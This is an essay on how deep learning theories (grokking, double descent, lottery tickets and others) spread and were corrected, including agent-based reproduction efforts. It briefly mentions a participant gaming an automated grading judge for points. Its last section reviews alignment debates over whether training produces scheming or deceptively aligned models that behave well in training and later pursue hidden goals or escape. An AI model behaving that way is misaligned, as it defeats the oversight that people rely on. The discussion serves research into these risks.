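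Varma and colleagues used this to predict that if a network has already grokked and then continues training on a small enough part of its original data, it should go back to memorizing. Nobody had reported this effect, which they called ungrokking. As predicted, test accuracy dropped from nearly perfect to nearly zero when the dataset was smaller than a fairly sharp threshold. They had also predicted that changing the strength of weight decay would not move the threshold, and the curves for different strengths almost coincided.

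Varma and colleagues also thought that networks trained on datasets near the critical size might end up with a mixture of both circuits and generalize only partly. At least 6 of 200 runs did. This is weaker support, because the theory allowed this outcome without requiring it, and they suspect that many of these runs would have generalized fully with more training.

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) challenged both explanations. They trained a two-layer network to add modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. It grokked even though its weight norm was rising. In their view, a network starts out "lazy", fitting the data as a linear model would, using the features its random initial weights provide. It only later enters the "rich" phase, in which it learns features that suit the task.

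Large initial weights make a network lazier. Multiplying its output by a large constant does too, but leaves the weights unchanged, so the two causes can be tested separately. Kumar and colleagues reduced only the output scale, and grokking disappeared in an image network that Liu and colleagues had made grok with large weights. The same change removed grokking from the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied.

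This is the most informative comparison of the three explanations, and it counts against weight norm as a general cause. Grokking does not require weight decay either. Power and colleagues had trained the network in their best-known example without it, and de Mello Koch and Ghosh later did the same. Varma and colleagues concede that this makes their explanation incomplete, and suspect that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to weight decay.

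But the lazy-to-rich shift is not necessary for grokking either. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking can occur in ridge regression, where the features never change. The lazy-to-rich account also does not obviously predict ungrokking, since a network that has grokked has already learned good features. It seems likely that grokking has several causes, and that anything that makes a network fit its training data quickly but generalize slowly can produce it.

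Some later work combines the explanations. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses training in which the network quickly approaches the lazy solution, then slowly drifts to the rich one. Weight decay can trigger or speed up this drift. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that weight decay was the main influence on whether and when networks grokked, and that generalization began at a consistent weight norm. This fits the norm theory, but *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) points out that the causal role of the norm remains unclear.

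### How widely it occurs

Grokking needs a dataset that is large enough to reveal the pattern but small enough to memorize quickly. Song and Ye (2026) turned this into a quantitative prediction in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*. They measured how long small transformers took to learn division modulo a prime number and how long to memorize an equal amount of random data. Larger models memorized faster, and consistent grokking began around the size where memorizing became as fast as generalizing.

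Larger primes mean larger tables, which take longer to memorize. Song and Ye extrapolated from primes up to 139 that no size of model would grok consistently beyond about 168. The trend held, but the boundary was only approximate. None of the sizes they tried grokked in all ten runs at 193, 197 or 199, but there were five exceptions at 173, 181 and 191.

Demonstrations of grokking outside arithmetic need unusual settings. To produce it on MNIST digits, Liu and colleagues used only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images and enlarged the initial weights. For film reviews, they used 1,000 examples and initial weights six times the normal size. With standard weights, the delay disappeared. Jeffares and van der Schaar add that attempts to find ordinary grokking in realistic settings have failed, and that the jump often looks less dramatic in plots of loss than of accuracy.

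The main claim to the contrary comes from *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025), which examined ten copies of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter language model, saved at different points in training. The model's loss on some groups of training texts levelled off well before its accuracy rose on related benchmark questions, a pattern the paper calls "local grokking".

That is much weaker than the original effect. Li and colleagues found no point at which the model had memorized most of its data and then suddenly generalized. The model saw most texts only about once and kept receiving new ones, so it may have learned from later texts how to answer the questions. A delay was also likely because Li and colleagues concentrated on texts the model had fitted early and grouped the questions by when its answers became reliably correct. Their results show that a model can keep improving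 after its loss on particular texts has levelled off, but this can happen without grokking.

### What small size made possible

Researchers took much less time to agree on how these networks add than on flat minima or the information bottleneck. Addition modulo 113 has so few possible inputs that Nanda and colleagues could check every one, and its mathematics is fully understood. They could write the proposed algorithm as an exact formula, compare it with every output, and substitute it for parts of the network. Zhong and colleagues proposed a different algorithm that made different numerical predictions for the same network, so researchers didn't have to argue about which indirect measure to trust.

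Small networks are also cheap to retrain. Ootani had drawn three striking conclusions from single runs, and all three failed when he repeated the experiments with different random choices of training examples and of the order in which the network saw them. Changing only the number of processor threads, which slightly alters how a computer rounds its sums, changed the outcome in 49 of 300 otherwise identical runs, though it had no detectable effect on the overall success rate. (He counted any run that reached 70% accuracy on held-out data as grokking, even if there was little delay.)

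These advantages help less with the cause of the delay. Researchers can work out a network's algorithm by examining it after training, but to find out why the network took so long to learn that algorithm, they need to compare many training runs that differ in one respect. Weight decay, initial weights and output scale can all change the delay, and changing just one of them can affect several of the proposed causes at once.

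## How the claims spread, who checked them and how long it took

Researchers took a year to test the first well-known explanation of grokking against a rival. They took almost five years to separate the causes of double descent, although the experiments that did so used only regression and decision trees. The table gives the dates for all six disputes and shows where each of the four claims stood in December 2026.

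In this section, a "challenge" is the first published evidence that a claim was wrong or too broad. A "controlled test" is the first experiment that separated the effect of the proposed cause from that of a rival cause. We measure the time to each from when the claim was first made public.

| Dispute | First public claim | First serious challenge | First controlled test | Does the effect exist? | How widely? | Is the proposed cause right? | Is the theory useful? |
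| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random labels | November 2016 | June 2017 (7 months) | November 2016 (no lag) | Yes | Widely, in large enough networks | Measures that ignore the labels fail, and no replacement has won | As a check on new bounds |
| Flat minima | September 2016 | March 2017 (6 months) | December 2019 (3 years 3 months) | Yes | Disappears or reverses in several newer settings | Not in general | Seeking flatness often raises accuracy |
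| Information bottleneck | March 2017 | October 2017 (7 months) | October 2017 (7 months) | In some networks | Depends on the network and the estimator | Not as first stated | Little so far |
| Lottery tickets | March 2018 | October 2018 (7 months) | September 2020 (2 years 6 months) | Yes | Small networks, and large ones only with rewinding | No evidence for it in large networks | Tickets cost too much to find |
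| Double descent | December 2018 | March 2020 (1 year 3 months) | October 2023 (4 years 10 months) | Yes | Near the interpolation threshold, with weak regularization | Settled for linear regression, open for deep networks | Mainly as a prompt for new theory |
| Grokking | October 2022 | October 2023 (1 year) | October 2023 (1 year) | Yes | Small datasets and unusual settings | Probably several causes | As a test case for analysing networks |

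The first challenges came from Arpit and colleagues on random labels, Dinh and colleagues on flat minima, Saxe and colleagues on the information bottleneck, and Liu, Sun and colleagues on lottery tickets. Nakkiran, who had helped show double descent in deep networks, found with Venkat and others that well-tuned regularization can remove the peak in test error. Kumar and colleagues challenged the weight-norm explanation of grokking.

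Each date is when a paper first went online, often months before a conference or journal published it. Choosing which paper counts is a judgement, and in several rows another choice would change the lag a lot:

- The random-label experiment was its own controlled test, because the training runs differed only in their labels. Nagarajan and Kolter did not test the newer bounds until February 2019, more than two years later.
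- For flat minima, the table uses the study by Jiang and colleagues, who compared networks that differed in one setting. If the question is whether training needs gradient noise, the test came from Geiping and colleagues in September 2021, five years after Keskar's paper.
- For lottery tickets, it uses the shuffled masks of Su and colleagues. Frankle and Carbin had already tried fresh random weights in their first paper, but that control could not show whether it mattered which individual weights the mask kept.
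- Hastie and colleagues showed in March 2019 that in one standard setting the second descent never gets below the first minimum. Someone could reasonably count this as the first challenge to double descent, only three months after the claim.
- Power and colleagues presented grokking at a workshop in May 2021 without settling on a cause. The clock for grokking therefore starts with the weight-norm theory of Liu, Michaud and Tegmark.

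In five of the six disputes, the first challenge came within a year. Controlled tests often took much longer, and the computing they required explains only part of the delay. Jiang and colleagues had to train more than 10,000 networks, but Curth and colleagues could have run their experiments with trees and regression on an ordinary computer in 2018. Belkin and colleagues had even disclosed the change of axis in their forest plot. One likely cause of the long wait is that every replication produced the same curve, so researchers had little reason to question its interpretation.

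### Talks, prizes and names

The information bottleneck theory reached a wide audience before anyone had published a test of it. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby posted their paper in March 2017. Tishby presented the theory at a conference in Berlin that summer, and AI researchers widely shared a video of the talk. On 21 September, Quanta Magazine published Natalie Wolchover's article *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning*, in which Geoffrey Hinton praised the talk's originality. Wolchover also briefly reported a doubt from Andrew Saxe, who had noticed that some very large networks seemed to generalize without a long compression phase. Saxe and colleagues posted their experiments on OpenReview about five weeks later, in a conference submission that the article's readers had no particular reason to look up.

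Prizes helped other claims spread. The random-label paper won a best paper award at ICLR in 2017. The lottery ticket paper won one in May 2019, two months after Frankle and colleagues posted the amendment that replaced the original version of the claim for large networks. Critics won prizes too. NeurIPS, another of the largest machine learning conferences, gave Nagarajan and Kolter an award in 2019 for their case against uniform convergence.

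The effect of a good name is harder to judge. "Grokking" comes from a 1961 science fiction novel by Robert Heinlein, where it means understanding something completely. Physicists and pattern recognition researchers had published the double descent peak several times since 1989 without attracting much notice, and it became famous only after Belkin and colleagues gave it that name. But they also connected it to neural networks, which many people then wanted explained, so the name was not the only reason it became famous.

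By June 2025, the papers that introduced double descent, lottery tickets and grokking had 7,272 citations between them, according to Jeffares and van der Schaar. They also searched the papers accepted at three large conferences in 2024 for the phrases "double descent", "grokking" and "lottery ticket". At least one of the phrases appeared in 149 papers at NeurIPS, 132 at ICML and 108 at ICLR, about 4% of all accepted papers. These counts include passing mentions and critical papers, so they measure how well known the effects are rather than how many people accept the original explanations.

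Released code speeds up both the spread of a claim and its correction. Saxe and colleagues could rerun the information bottleneck experiment with the original code, reproduce the two phases, and then change only the activation function. Without that code, readers could have attributed the lack of compression in ReLU networks to some other difference in the setup.

### Why corrections get less attention

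A journal can attach a correction to a paper or retract it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that the largest machine learning conferences generally can't do either. The conferences have no editorial board that can remove an accepted paper and no process for adding errata. Authors may withdraw their own work, but few do, even after admitting a mistake. ICLR lets anyone comment publicly on OpenReview, where the information bottleneck exchange took place, but these comments are easy to miss and no independent expert checks them.

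Schaeffer and colleagues give an example of how little attention a critique can get. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and others published "Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, They are Features", about the tiny changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. Nakkiran replied in the online journal Distill with "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too". The reply has about 2% as many citations as the original.

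One pair of papers is weak evidence. Most follow-ups to a famous paper get far fewer citations than it does, whether or not they criticize it. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge relying partly on anecdotes and personal experience, because hardly anyone has studied what happens to critiques after publication.

The six disputes don't fit their complaint very well. Dinh and colleagues published at ICML, Saxe and colleagues at ICLR, and both Nagarajan and Kolter and Curth and colleagues at NeurIPS. But these are disputes over famous claims, and fame attracts critics. Errors in less celebrated work can last longer:

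- A 2020 OpenAI paper on learning from human feedback gave a formula for how far a model's behaviour shifts when it generates several answers and keeps the best. Other researchers used the formula to study what happens when a model is optimized too hard against a learned score. It turned out to be only an upper bound, and Schaeffer and colleagues know of nobody who has checked how this affects the earlier results.
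- A method called Doc2Vec has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two inventors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible, but a reader has to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.
- In 2021 Rishabh Agarwal and others re-examined more than 16 prominent publications in deep reinforcement learning, some of them six years old, and concluded that many of the algorithms were not the improvements their inventors had reported.

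Compared with these cases, a challenge within seven months looks fast.

Schaeffer and colleagues think better peer review is an impractical remedy. NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, about ten times as many as a decade before, and the number of qualified reviewers has grown much more slowly. Reviewers are unpaid, and some review only because they have submitted a paper themselves. They have a few weeks, and finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters usually takes longer. Their argument is plausible for the disputes here, since no reviewer could have trained thousands of networks to find out whether flatness predicts test error.

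They propose that conferences review critiques separately, publish them with the same prestige as other papers, and link each one to the paper it criticizes. In ordinary review, the reviewers are often indifferent to the criticized work, and occasionally they are among its authors. They also discuss three objections to the proposal. The first is that good critiques already get into the main conferences, and the reinforcement learning critique won an award. The second is that a special track might fill up with nitpicking and personal attacks. The third is that a critique can itself be wrong. One group reported that a defence against adversarial examples did not work, then found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims.

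The last objection seems the most serious, because a mistaken refutation with a conference's approval would be hard to undo, for the reasons Schaeffer and colleagues list. They respond by proposing stricter review that includes the criticized authors. That would probably help, but both sides took part in the OpenReview exchange over the information bottleneck and did not reach agreement.

### A reproducibility track at NeurIPS

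Part of this proposal came true in 2026, when NeurIPS made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official part of the conference. Joelle Pineau had started the challenge at ICLR in 2018 as a small community experiment. The announcement, *MLRC 2026*, describes incentives as the main obstacle. A reproduction introduces no new method and sets no record, so researchers have little career incentive to spend months on one. The organizers therefore moved the challenge from workshops to a respected journal, Transactions on Machine Learning Research, then to its own meeting in 2025, and finally to NeurIPS. Papers must still pass the journal's review first.

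The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, whose authors are due to present them in Sydney on 10 December. Judging by their titles, none is about the six disputes, though two re-examine the same paper on reading a network's workings directly from its weights. The main conference, by comparison, has thousands of papers.

One of the awards went to Schaeffer and two colleagues for a critique they had offered in 2025 as a sample of what a refutations track could publish. It concerns min-p sampling, a rule for choosing a language model's next word that excludes improbable ones. The original paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR in 2025, and the conference selected it for a talk. According to *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy* (Schaeffer, 2026), a labmate of Schaeffer's spent three months trying to improve on the method, then discovered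 that almost any sampling rule could look like the best one if it was tuned more than its rivals. Using the original code, Schaeffer's group concluded that the evidence did not support the paper's central claim.

The track accepts failed reproductions and studies that extend a finding to new data or networks, so it best suits existence and scope claims. NeurIPS also says that reproducibility is not a yes-or-no matter and that the most insightful past submissions engaged closely with particular claims.

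### Coding agents check a conference

The much larger effort of 2026 used coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro*, which ran from 15 July to 2 August, invited anyone to use one to try to reproduce a paper from that year's ICML and publish a log of the results. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants extracted 35,908 claims from 2,226 papers and produced 6,816 logs.

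| Outcome | Papers | Share of papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one verified claim | about 1,135 | 51% |
| Every claim reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one falsified or contested claim | about 510 | 23% |
| Conflicting results from independent teams | 242 | 11% |

A paper can appear in several rows. Many of the remaining cases were inconclusive because code or data was missing or the agents had tested a claim only at a small scale. Some of the problems were real, including a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function that differed between the program and the paper, and an evaluation distorted by the filler tokens that pad texts to equal length. Several authors confirmed the findings and began making corrections. But some of the claimed falsifications were wrong, and Abid concludes that people still need to oversee the process.

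An automated judge gave the verdicts. Under Hugging Face's rules, a full reproduction and a full falsification each earned two points per claim, and a small-scale test earned one. Awarding the same points for either result is sensible because it removes the incentive to confirm claims, but the rules still rewarded quantity. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, examined a paper on diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of a text in any order. The participant gave five maths problems to Claude Haiku, which is not a diffusion model, and expected to earn five points for the attempt.

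Two teams can reach conflicting verdicts on a claim without either making a mistake. In a discussion on Hugging Face, one participant explained how a claim had been both verified and falsified. One team had tested it at the end of its range and the other in the middle. The judge had graded each log on its own evidence, so the participant concluded that the verdict described the log rather than the paper.

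A second effort looked at fewer papers in more depth. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "OpenAI researcher: we no longer read papers", describes a review of all 168 papers that ICML had selected for talks. SAI, a group co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, completed 105 reproductions. It reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of these papers and more than 80% in only eight. Huxiu overstates the result by presenting the others as having failed. Common reasons for a low score were programs that would not run, missing files and models that were no longer available. In those cases nobody could check the claim, which may still be true. The median reproduction cost about $8,900, and 17 cost more than $100,000 each.

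Agents can also compare a paper with its code without rerunning everything. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues did this for 100 randomly chosen papers, 87 of which had code, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. Their system reported 609 discrepancies, and it could locate the code behind every result it traced in only 8% of the papers. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the discrepancies and judged 1.7% of them incorrect, or 10% counting trivial ones. The study won the reproducibility track's best paper award.

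The agents are improving, too. Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained a model with 27 billion weights to replicate papers, and it did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on papers it had not trained on. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026), agents worked from the text of four papers and, according to the summary *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, matched all 158 of the results they had set out to reproduce over twelve runs. But a person or an agent has to decide what a paper claims before any experiment starts, and these agents divided the same paper into claims differently when they repeated it.

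### Rerunning a result and testing its interpretation

A coding agent that reran the original program from the 2017 information bottleneck paper would have seen a fitting phase and a compression phase, and collected full points for both. An agent that reran the forests in the 2018 double descent paper would have drawn the same curve as Belkin and colleagues. Both agents would have been correct to report that the results reproduced, but rerunning the code would not have shown that the first result depended on the activation function and the bins, or that the second came from joining two different axes.

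Schaeffer and colleagues chose the word "refutations" over "reproducibility" for this reason. Their example is model collapse, the prediction that AI models will get rapidly worse as they train on text and images made by earlier models. The papers behind the prediction reported real results, but they had trained each new model only on the output of the one before. When Schaeffer and others kept the original human-made data in the mixture, the models got little or no worse. (Several of the people making this argument also ran those experiments, so they are not neutral about the example.)

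Vague claims are even harder to test. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini on InstaHide, a method for hiding private training data. Carlini argued that nobody could ever show InstaHide was broken, because its inventors called it private without defining privacy. Parts of the double descent hypothesis had a similar weakness, since it included no definition of "close" to the threshold.

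Rerunning experiments settles some questions. Ootani's three conclusions about grokking all failed when he repeated the runs with different random choices, and an agent could have done those reruns overnight. Hong, a participant in the ICML effort, used an agent to check *To Grok Grokking*, including its theorem about ridge regression. Checking the theorem cannot show why Power and colleagues' transformers took so long to generalize, because the theorem is about a different model.

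The hard part of testing an interpretation is thinking of an experiment that would distinguish it from other interpretations. Running the experiment may be as easy as replacing tanh with ReLU. AI agents could already run many such experiments, but it is unclear whether they can choose good ones.

The nearest evidence is discouraging, although it concerns proposals for AI safety research, not theories of deep learning. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had experienced researchers score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then tested whether models could pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Most models' scores were statistically hard to distinguish from chance, even for some models that do very well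 on other difficult tasks.

With so few pairs of proposals, each model's score is uncertain by plus or minus about ten percentage points. The human score is also somewhat inflated. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues raised agreement by having them talk in pairs, keeping only the judgements they felt strongly about, and then using only pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance, because the researchers spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal and the models wrote little and could not search the web.

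Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. Claude Fable 5 already did better, scoring 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals were written for different prompts. But in TASTE, a model only has to choose between two finished proposals, whereas Saxe's group and Curth's had to come up with their own experiments.

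## How alignment researchers used these theories

Alignment researchers were among the people most harmed when a theory was corrected slowly, because they were already building on it. They argued about deep learning theory mostly in public, on LessWrong and its more specialized sister site, the Alignment Forum. When many networks would fit the training data equally well, they wanted to know which kind training would produce. A training method's tendency to produce some of these networks rather than others is called its inductive bias.

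In a 2019 paper, Evan Hubinger and others described one kind of network they feared, the mesa-optimizer. This is a trained network that itself searches for actions that score highly on some internal objective, which may match the developers' objective only on the training data. In the worst case, the network behaves well during training because this helps it pursue a different goal later. Hubinger calls this deceptive alignment, and Joe Carlsmith, another researcher, calls much the same thing scheming.

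### Double descent and the simplicity of large models

In December 2019, on the day Nakkiran and colleagues released their paper on double descent in deep networks, Hubinger published a summary, *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah then asked him why the effect mattered so much. Hubinger answered less than two weeks later in *Inductive biases stick around* (2019). His argument runs roughly as follows:

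1. Beyond the interpolation threshold, all models fit the training data, but larger ones do better on new data.
2. The fit to the data cannot explain this difference, so it must come from the inductive bias, which has more models to choose from when the network is larger.
3. The bias is approximately a preference for simplicity, so the larger models are in some sense simpler.
4. Mesa-optimizers are simple, because one general search procedure can replace many separate rules.
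5. The case for expecting mesa-optimizers therefore does not weaken as models grow, and may get stronger.

In the comments, a reader called samsamoa soon pointed out that early stopping removes the peak, and that engineers stop training early in realistic settings. Shah accepted that double descent occurs in some situations, but not in most realistic ones. He also expected powerful AI systems to be far too small to fit all their training data, which was a good guess for language models. In that case, the behaviour of models past the threshold would hardly matter.

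About a year later, LessWrong readers reviewed the best posts of 2019. One complained that Hubinger's summary had not made clear that its colour plots of ResNet-18 came from data with 15% label noise, or that the networks were smaller than usual. They added that the effect basically disappeared in image classification without label noise. That was slightly too strong, since the peak also appeared with clean CIFAR-100 labels. Other readers were much more enthusiastic, and one wrote that the post had noticeably changed their expectations about when advanced AI would arrive.

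John Maxwell made what seems the most damaging objection, that "simple" can mean either that a function is smooth or that it has a short description. Weight decay makes a function smoother without shortening its description, while rounding the weights shortens the description without making the function smoother. The argument that mesa-optimizers are simple is about short descriptions, but the best evidence that larger models are simpler was about smoothness, as in the curves that Belkin and colleagues fitted to ten points. And even if training favours functions with short descriptions, and mesa-optimizers have short descriptions, it does not follow that training favours mesa-optimizers. Maxwell compared this inference to seeing a cat and expecting a dog because both are mammals.

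In a footnote defining simplicity, Hubinger reasons that if two models fit the data equally well and one generalizes better, then by Occam's razor that one must be simpler. This makes larger models simpler almost by definition, but leaves open whether mesa-optimizers are simple in the same sense.

Another commenter doubted that search is compact inside a neural network. A search program is short because it runs the same few lines many times. A basic feedforward network uses each weight only once per input, so it needs a separate set of weights for every round of the search. This objection is weaker for a language model that writes out its reasoning, because the model reuses the same weights for every word.

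When Hubinger used double descent, the finding was a year old and the evidence for it in deep networks was brand new. The effect has since held up, but in a narrower range of conditions, and its best-understood cause is a fall in variance rather than a general preference for short descriptions. The claim that increasing model size in itself makes mesa-optimizers more likely depended on that general preference and has lost most of its support.

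Hubinger's more modest point, that inductive biases still matter in large models, depends only on the fact that many different networks can fit the same data. The broader worry about mesa-optimizers does not depend on double descent either. Shah said so at the time, noting that humans should count as mesa-optimizers even though their brains are nowhere near large enough to memorize everything they experience.

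The objections did not change Hubinger's reasoning much. In the 2024 debate about scheming, he again argued that larger networks must have a stronger bias toward simplicity, because they generalize better.

### Deceptive lottery tickets

Frankle and Carbin tested whether small subnetworks can learn a task on their own, but they didn't test their conjecture that ordinary training works by finding such a subnetwork. On the forums, people gradually came to use "lottery ticket hypothesis" to mean the conjecture.

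Hubinger's first double descent post described the lottery ticket hypothesis as an account of why large networks work well. He suggested, labelling the idea speculation, that a network at the interpolation threshold has to use all its weights, whereas a larger one can rely on its winning tickets. In *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Alex Flint (2021) quoted the hypothesis and the conjecture separately and noted that Frankle and Carbin had not tested the conjecture. For the rest of the post, he called the conjecture "the lottery ticket hypothesis" because other people did.

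He was right that researchers outside alignment had the same habit. *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization* reports that machine learning researchers often use the lottery metaphor to explain why large networks are needed, although the metaphor came from pruning experiments.

Daniel Kokotajlo's popular summary made a stronger claim than the conjecture, and John Wentworth then proposed a replacement for it in *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021).

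| Version | What the untrained network contains | What training does | Evidence by 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tested hypothesis | A subnetwork that can learn the task alone | No claim about the full network | Good for small networks, but large ones needed rewinding |
| Conjecture | The same | Finds and trains that subnetwork | No direct test |
| Kokotajlo's summary | A subnetwork already decent at the task | Strengthens it and weakens the others | Such subnetworks appear after pruning, which itself does much of the learning |
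| Wentworth's revision | Many functions within reach of small weight changes | Picks one that fits the data, roughly at random | Good for some very wide networks that learn no new features |

Wentworth doubted that an untrained network contains anything like a working dog detector. A subnetwork might recognize dogs once someone deletes the connections around it, but until then those connections change what its units compute. Choosing which weights to delete is therefore a form of training. Flint pointed out that "decent" performance could still be weak. One set of untrained subnetworks misclassified 20% of MNIST digits, far better than the 90% expected from guessing but worse than the 12% error of a simple linear classifier.

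In Wentworth's version, the tickets are functions of the form

F(x) = f(x, θ₀) + Δθ × (gradient of f with respect to the weights, at θ₀)

where f(x, θ₀) is the output of the untrained network for input x and Δθ is a change to its weights. Each choice of Δθ gives another ticket. The formula treats the output as if it changed in a straight line with the weights, which is accurate only for small changes. If the output is w₁ × w₂ × x and both weights start at 1, adding 0.01 to each multiplies the output by 1.0201, and the formula gives 1.02. Adding 2 to each multiplies the output by 9, but the formula gives only 5.

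Abram Demski argued that if training only discards the tickets that fit the data badly and picks one of the rest at random, deceptive tickets may be present from the beginning. A deceptive ticket that behaves perfectly in training would then be as likely to win as any other. In Kokotajlo's summary of the argument, deceptive tickets that score well should also outnumber aligned ones, so we should expect deception.

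Wentworth thought the important question for alignment was whether training selects a ready-made model or constructs one step by step. Evolution took a long time to build anything that pursues goals. If training only selects, developers may have no such gradual build-up to notice or interrupt.

Readers found the main weaknesses almost at once. Daniel Filan pointed out that the original paper showed only what a subnetwork could do when trained alone, not that training the full network "finds" a ticket, and that the same weights might behave differently inside the full network. He also linked to 2019 work by Frankle and colleagues showing that the original hypothesis failed for large networks. Another reader, interstice, noted that Wentworth's version cannot explain feature learning, because it has individual units computing the same functions throughout training. This is the "lazy" regime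 from the grokking debate, and a network in it could hardly develop the complex concepts that deception requires unless they were available at the start.

Better evidence about tickets would not fix another problem with the argument. The same collection of functions includes many that fit the training data and fail on everything else. If training were equally likely to pick any function that fits the data, networks would rarely generalize. Wentworth recognized this, replying to one reader that the initial collection must be biased towards functions that generalize well. But if some tickets are much more likely than others, counting the deceptive ones is not enough to estimate how likely training is to pick one.

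Demski presented his claim as contentious and limited it to some versions of the hypothesis. He was right to be cautious, because the claim that deceptive circuits exist before training depended entirely on those versions. The conjecture has since weakened, as it now seems that tickets succeed largely by relearning a solution the full network has already found. This evidence doesn't rule out or make less likely that a network could still become deceptive during training.

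The correction spread unevenly. Flint read Filan's exchange with Kokotajlo within weeks and agreed that the original experiments did not imply Kokotajlo's summary, though he still thought the later pruning results supported it. Two years later, *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2023) again pointed out that a popular explanation required the conjecture, not just the hypothesis. It also reported seeing little discussion in the alignment community of the evidence behind the idea.

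### Counting possible schemers

Kokotajlo's step from "more numerous" to "more likely" also appears in arguments that do not mention lottery tickets. In a 2022 talk on deceptive alignment, Hubinger introduced simplicity by asking how many models there are of each kind. Carlsmith (2023) examined this argument at length in *Scheming AIs*. According to this argument, a model that is not scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward in training, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because it will behave well in training whatever the goal is. There are therefore "more" schemers, and other things being equal, training should produce one.

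Carlsmith preferred a "hazy" version to this strict one, which he did not endorse. In the hazy version, the many ways of becoming a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously unless something about training rules it out. He admitted that this version was not especially principled, but he thought that much of the reason to expect schemers rests on some form of counting.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). A network has to compute a fairly specific function to generalize, but it can overfit in countless ways. By the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce a network that overfits.

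They used four-digit addition as an example. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair has about 430 million digits. Counting only the assignments that fit 992 training pairs barely reduces the number of digits. A function picked uniformly at random from those that fit would get only about one in 20,000 of the other sums right, but real networks learn to add.

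Networks generalize even though they could fit their training data in ways that don't generalize. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks with an extra reward for getting held-out examples wrong. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would give 50%. An ordinary network scored 98.5%, and some of the bad solutions were close to it in weight space.

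Belrose and Pope also wrote that wider networks never generalize worse than narrow ones if engineers scale the training settings properly. This is too strong as a general rule, because there is evidence that the best network size for a fixed dataset can be limited. But the parody depends only on networks usually generalizing.

Hubinger answered that the parody counts functions when it should count settings of the weights. Training adjusts weights, and many settings can compute the same function. Suppose the weights hold 1,000 bits. A general rule takes 100 of them, so the other 900 can have any values, and 2⁹⁰⁰ settings carry out the rule. Memorizing the training data takes 600 bits, and the other 400 determine the answers on all other inputs. There are many more memorizing functions than general ones, but only 2⁴⁰⁰ settings produce any of them.

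*Neural Redshift* (Teney, Nicolicioiu et al., 2024) supports the distinction between counting weight settings and counting functions. In untrained networks with weights drawn uniformly at random, some functions turned up far more often than others. Counting weight settings can therefore predict generalization even where counting functions predicts overfitting.

Steven Byrnes applied the same reasoning to goals. If a network has to store the intended goal, that takes up space. A schemer could save that space by taking whatever goal the leftover bits happened to specify. But scheming also requires extra machinery. If the intended goal takes g bits and the machinery takes s, the ratio of schemers to aligned models is about

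2^(g − s)

Schemers outnumber aligned models by about a million to one if g is 20 bits larger than s, and the ratio is reversed if g is 20 bits smaller. Byrnes argued that s should be small because a very capable AI would already have most of the machinery that scheming needs. Carlsmith thought the extra thinking that scheming requires probably mattered more than the advantage of a simpler goal. Nobody has measured either number, and Hubinger agreed that researchers do not understand the space of network weights well enough to do this kind of count properly.

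The calculation also assumes that a goal is a separate part of the network. Belrose and Pope instead think a goal is just a convenient description of many learned behaviours. Carlsmith replied that people sometimes represent a goal explicitly, for example when they book a flight because they want to go to New York, and that an AI might too.

Good test scores cannot settle the dispute, because a schemer would also do well on the test set. The evidence that networks generalize refutes the claim that whatever is more numerous is more likely, but it does not show that training avoids schemers. Carlsmith compared the situation to guessing where Bob had dinner in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If Bob played golf in a town with many more cinemas than golf courses, counting the options failed to predict how he spent his free time, but that is little evidence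 about what food he likes. Belrose and Pope need direct evidence about which goals training favours to support their conclusion that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

Some alignment researchers argued against scheming partly because networks tend to learn functions that change little when the input changes, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could escape. But such tendencies vary. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, 2025) found that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is close to ideal for classifying images but not for some other tasks, and that changing the activation function can change the bias. An argument based on what neural networks tend to learn may therefore fail for a different design.

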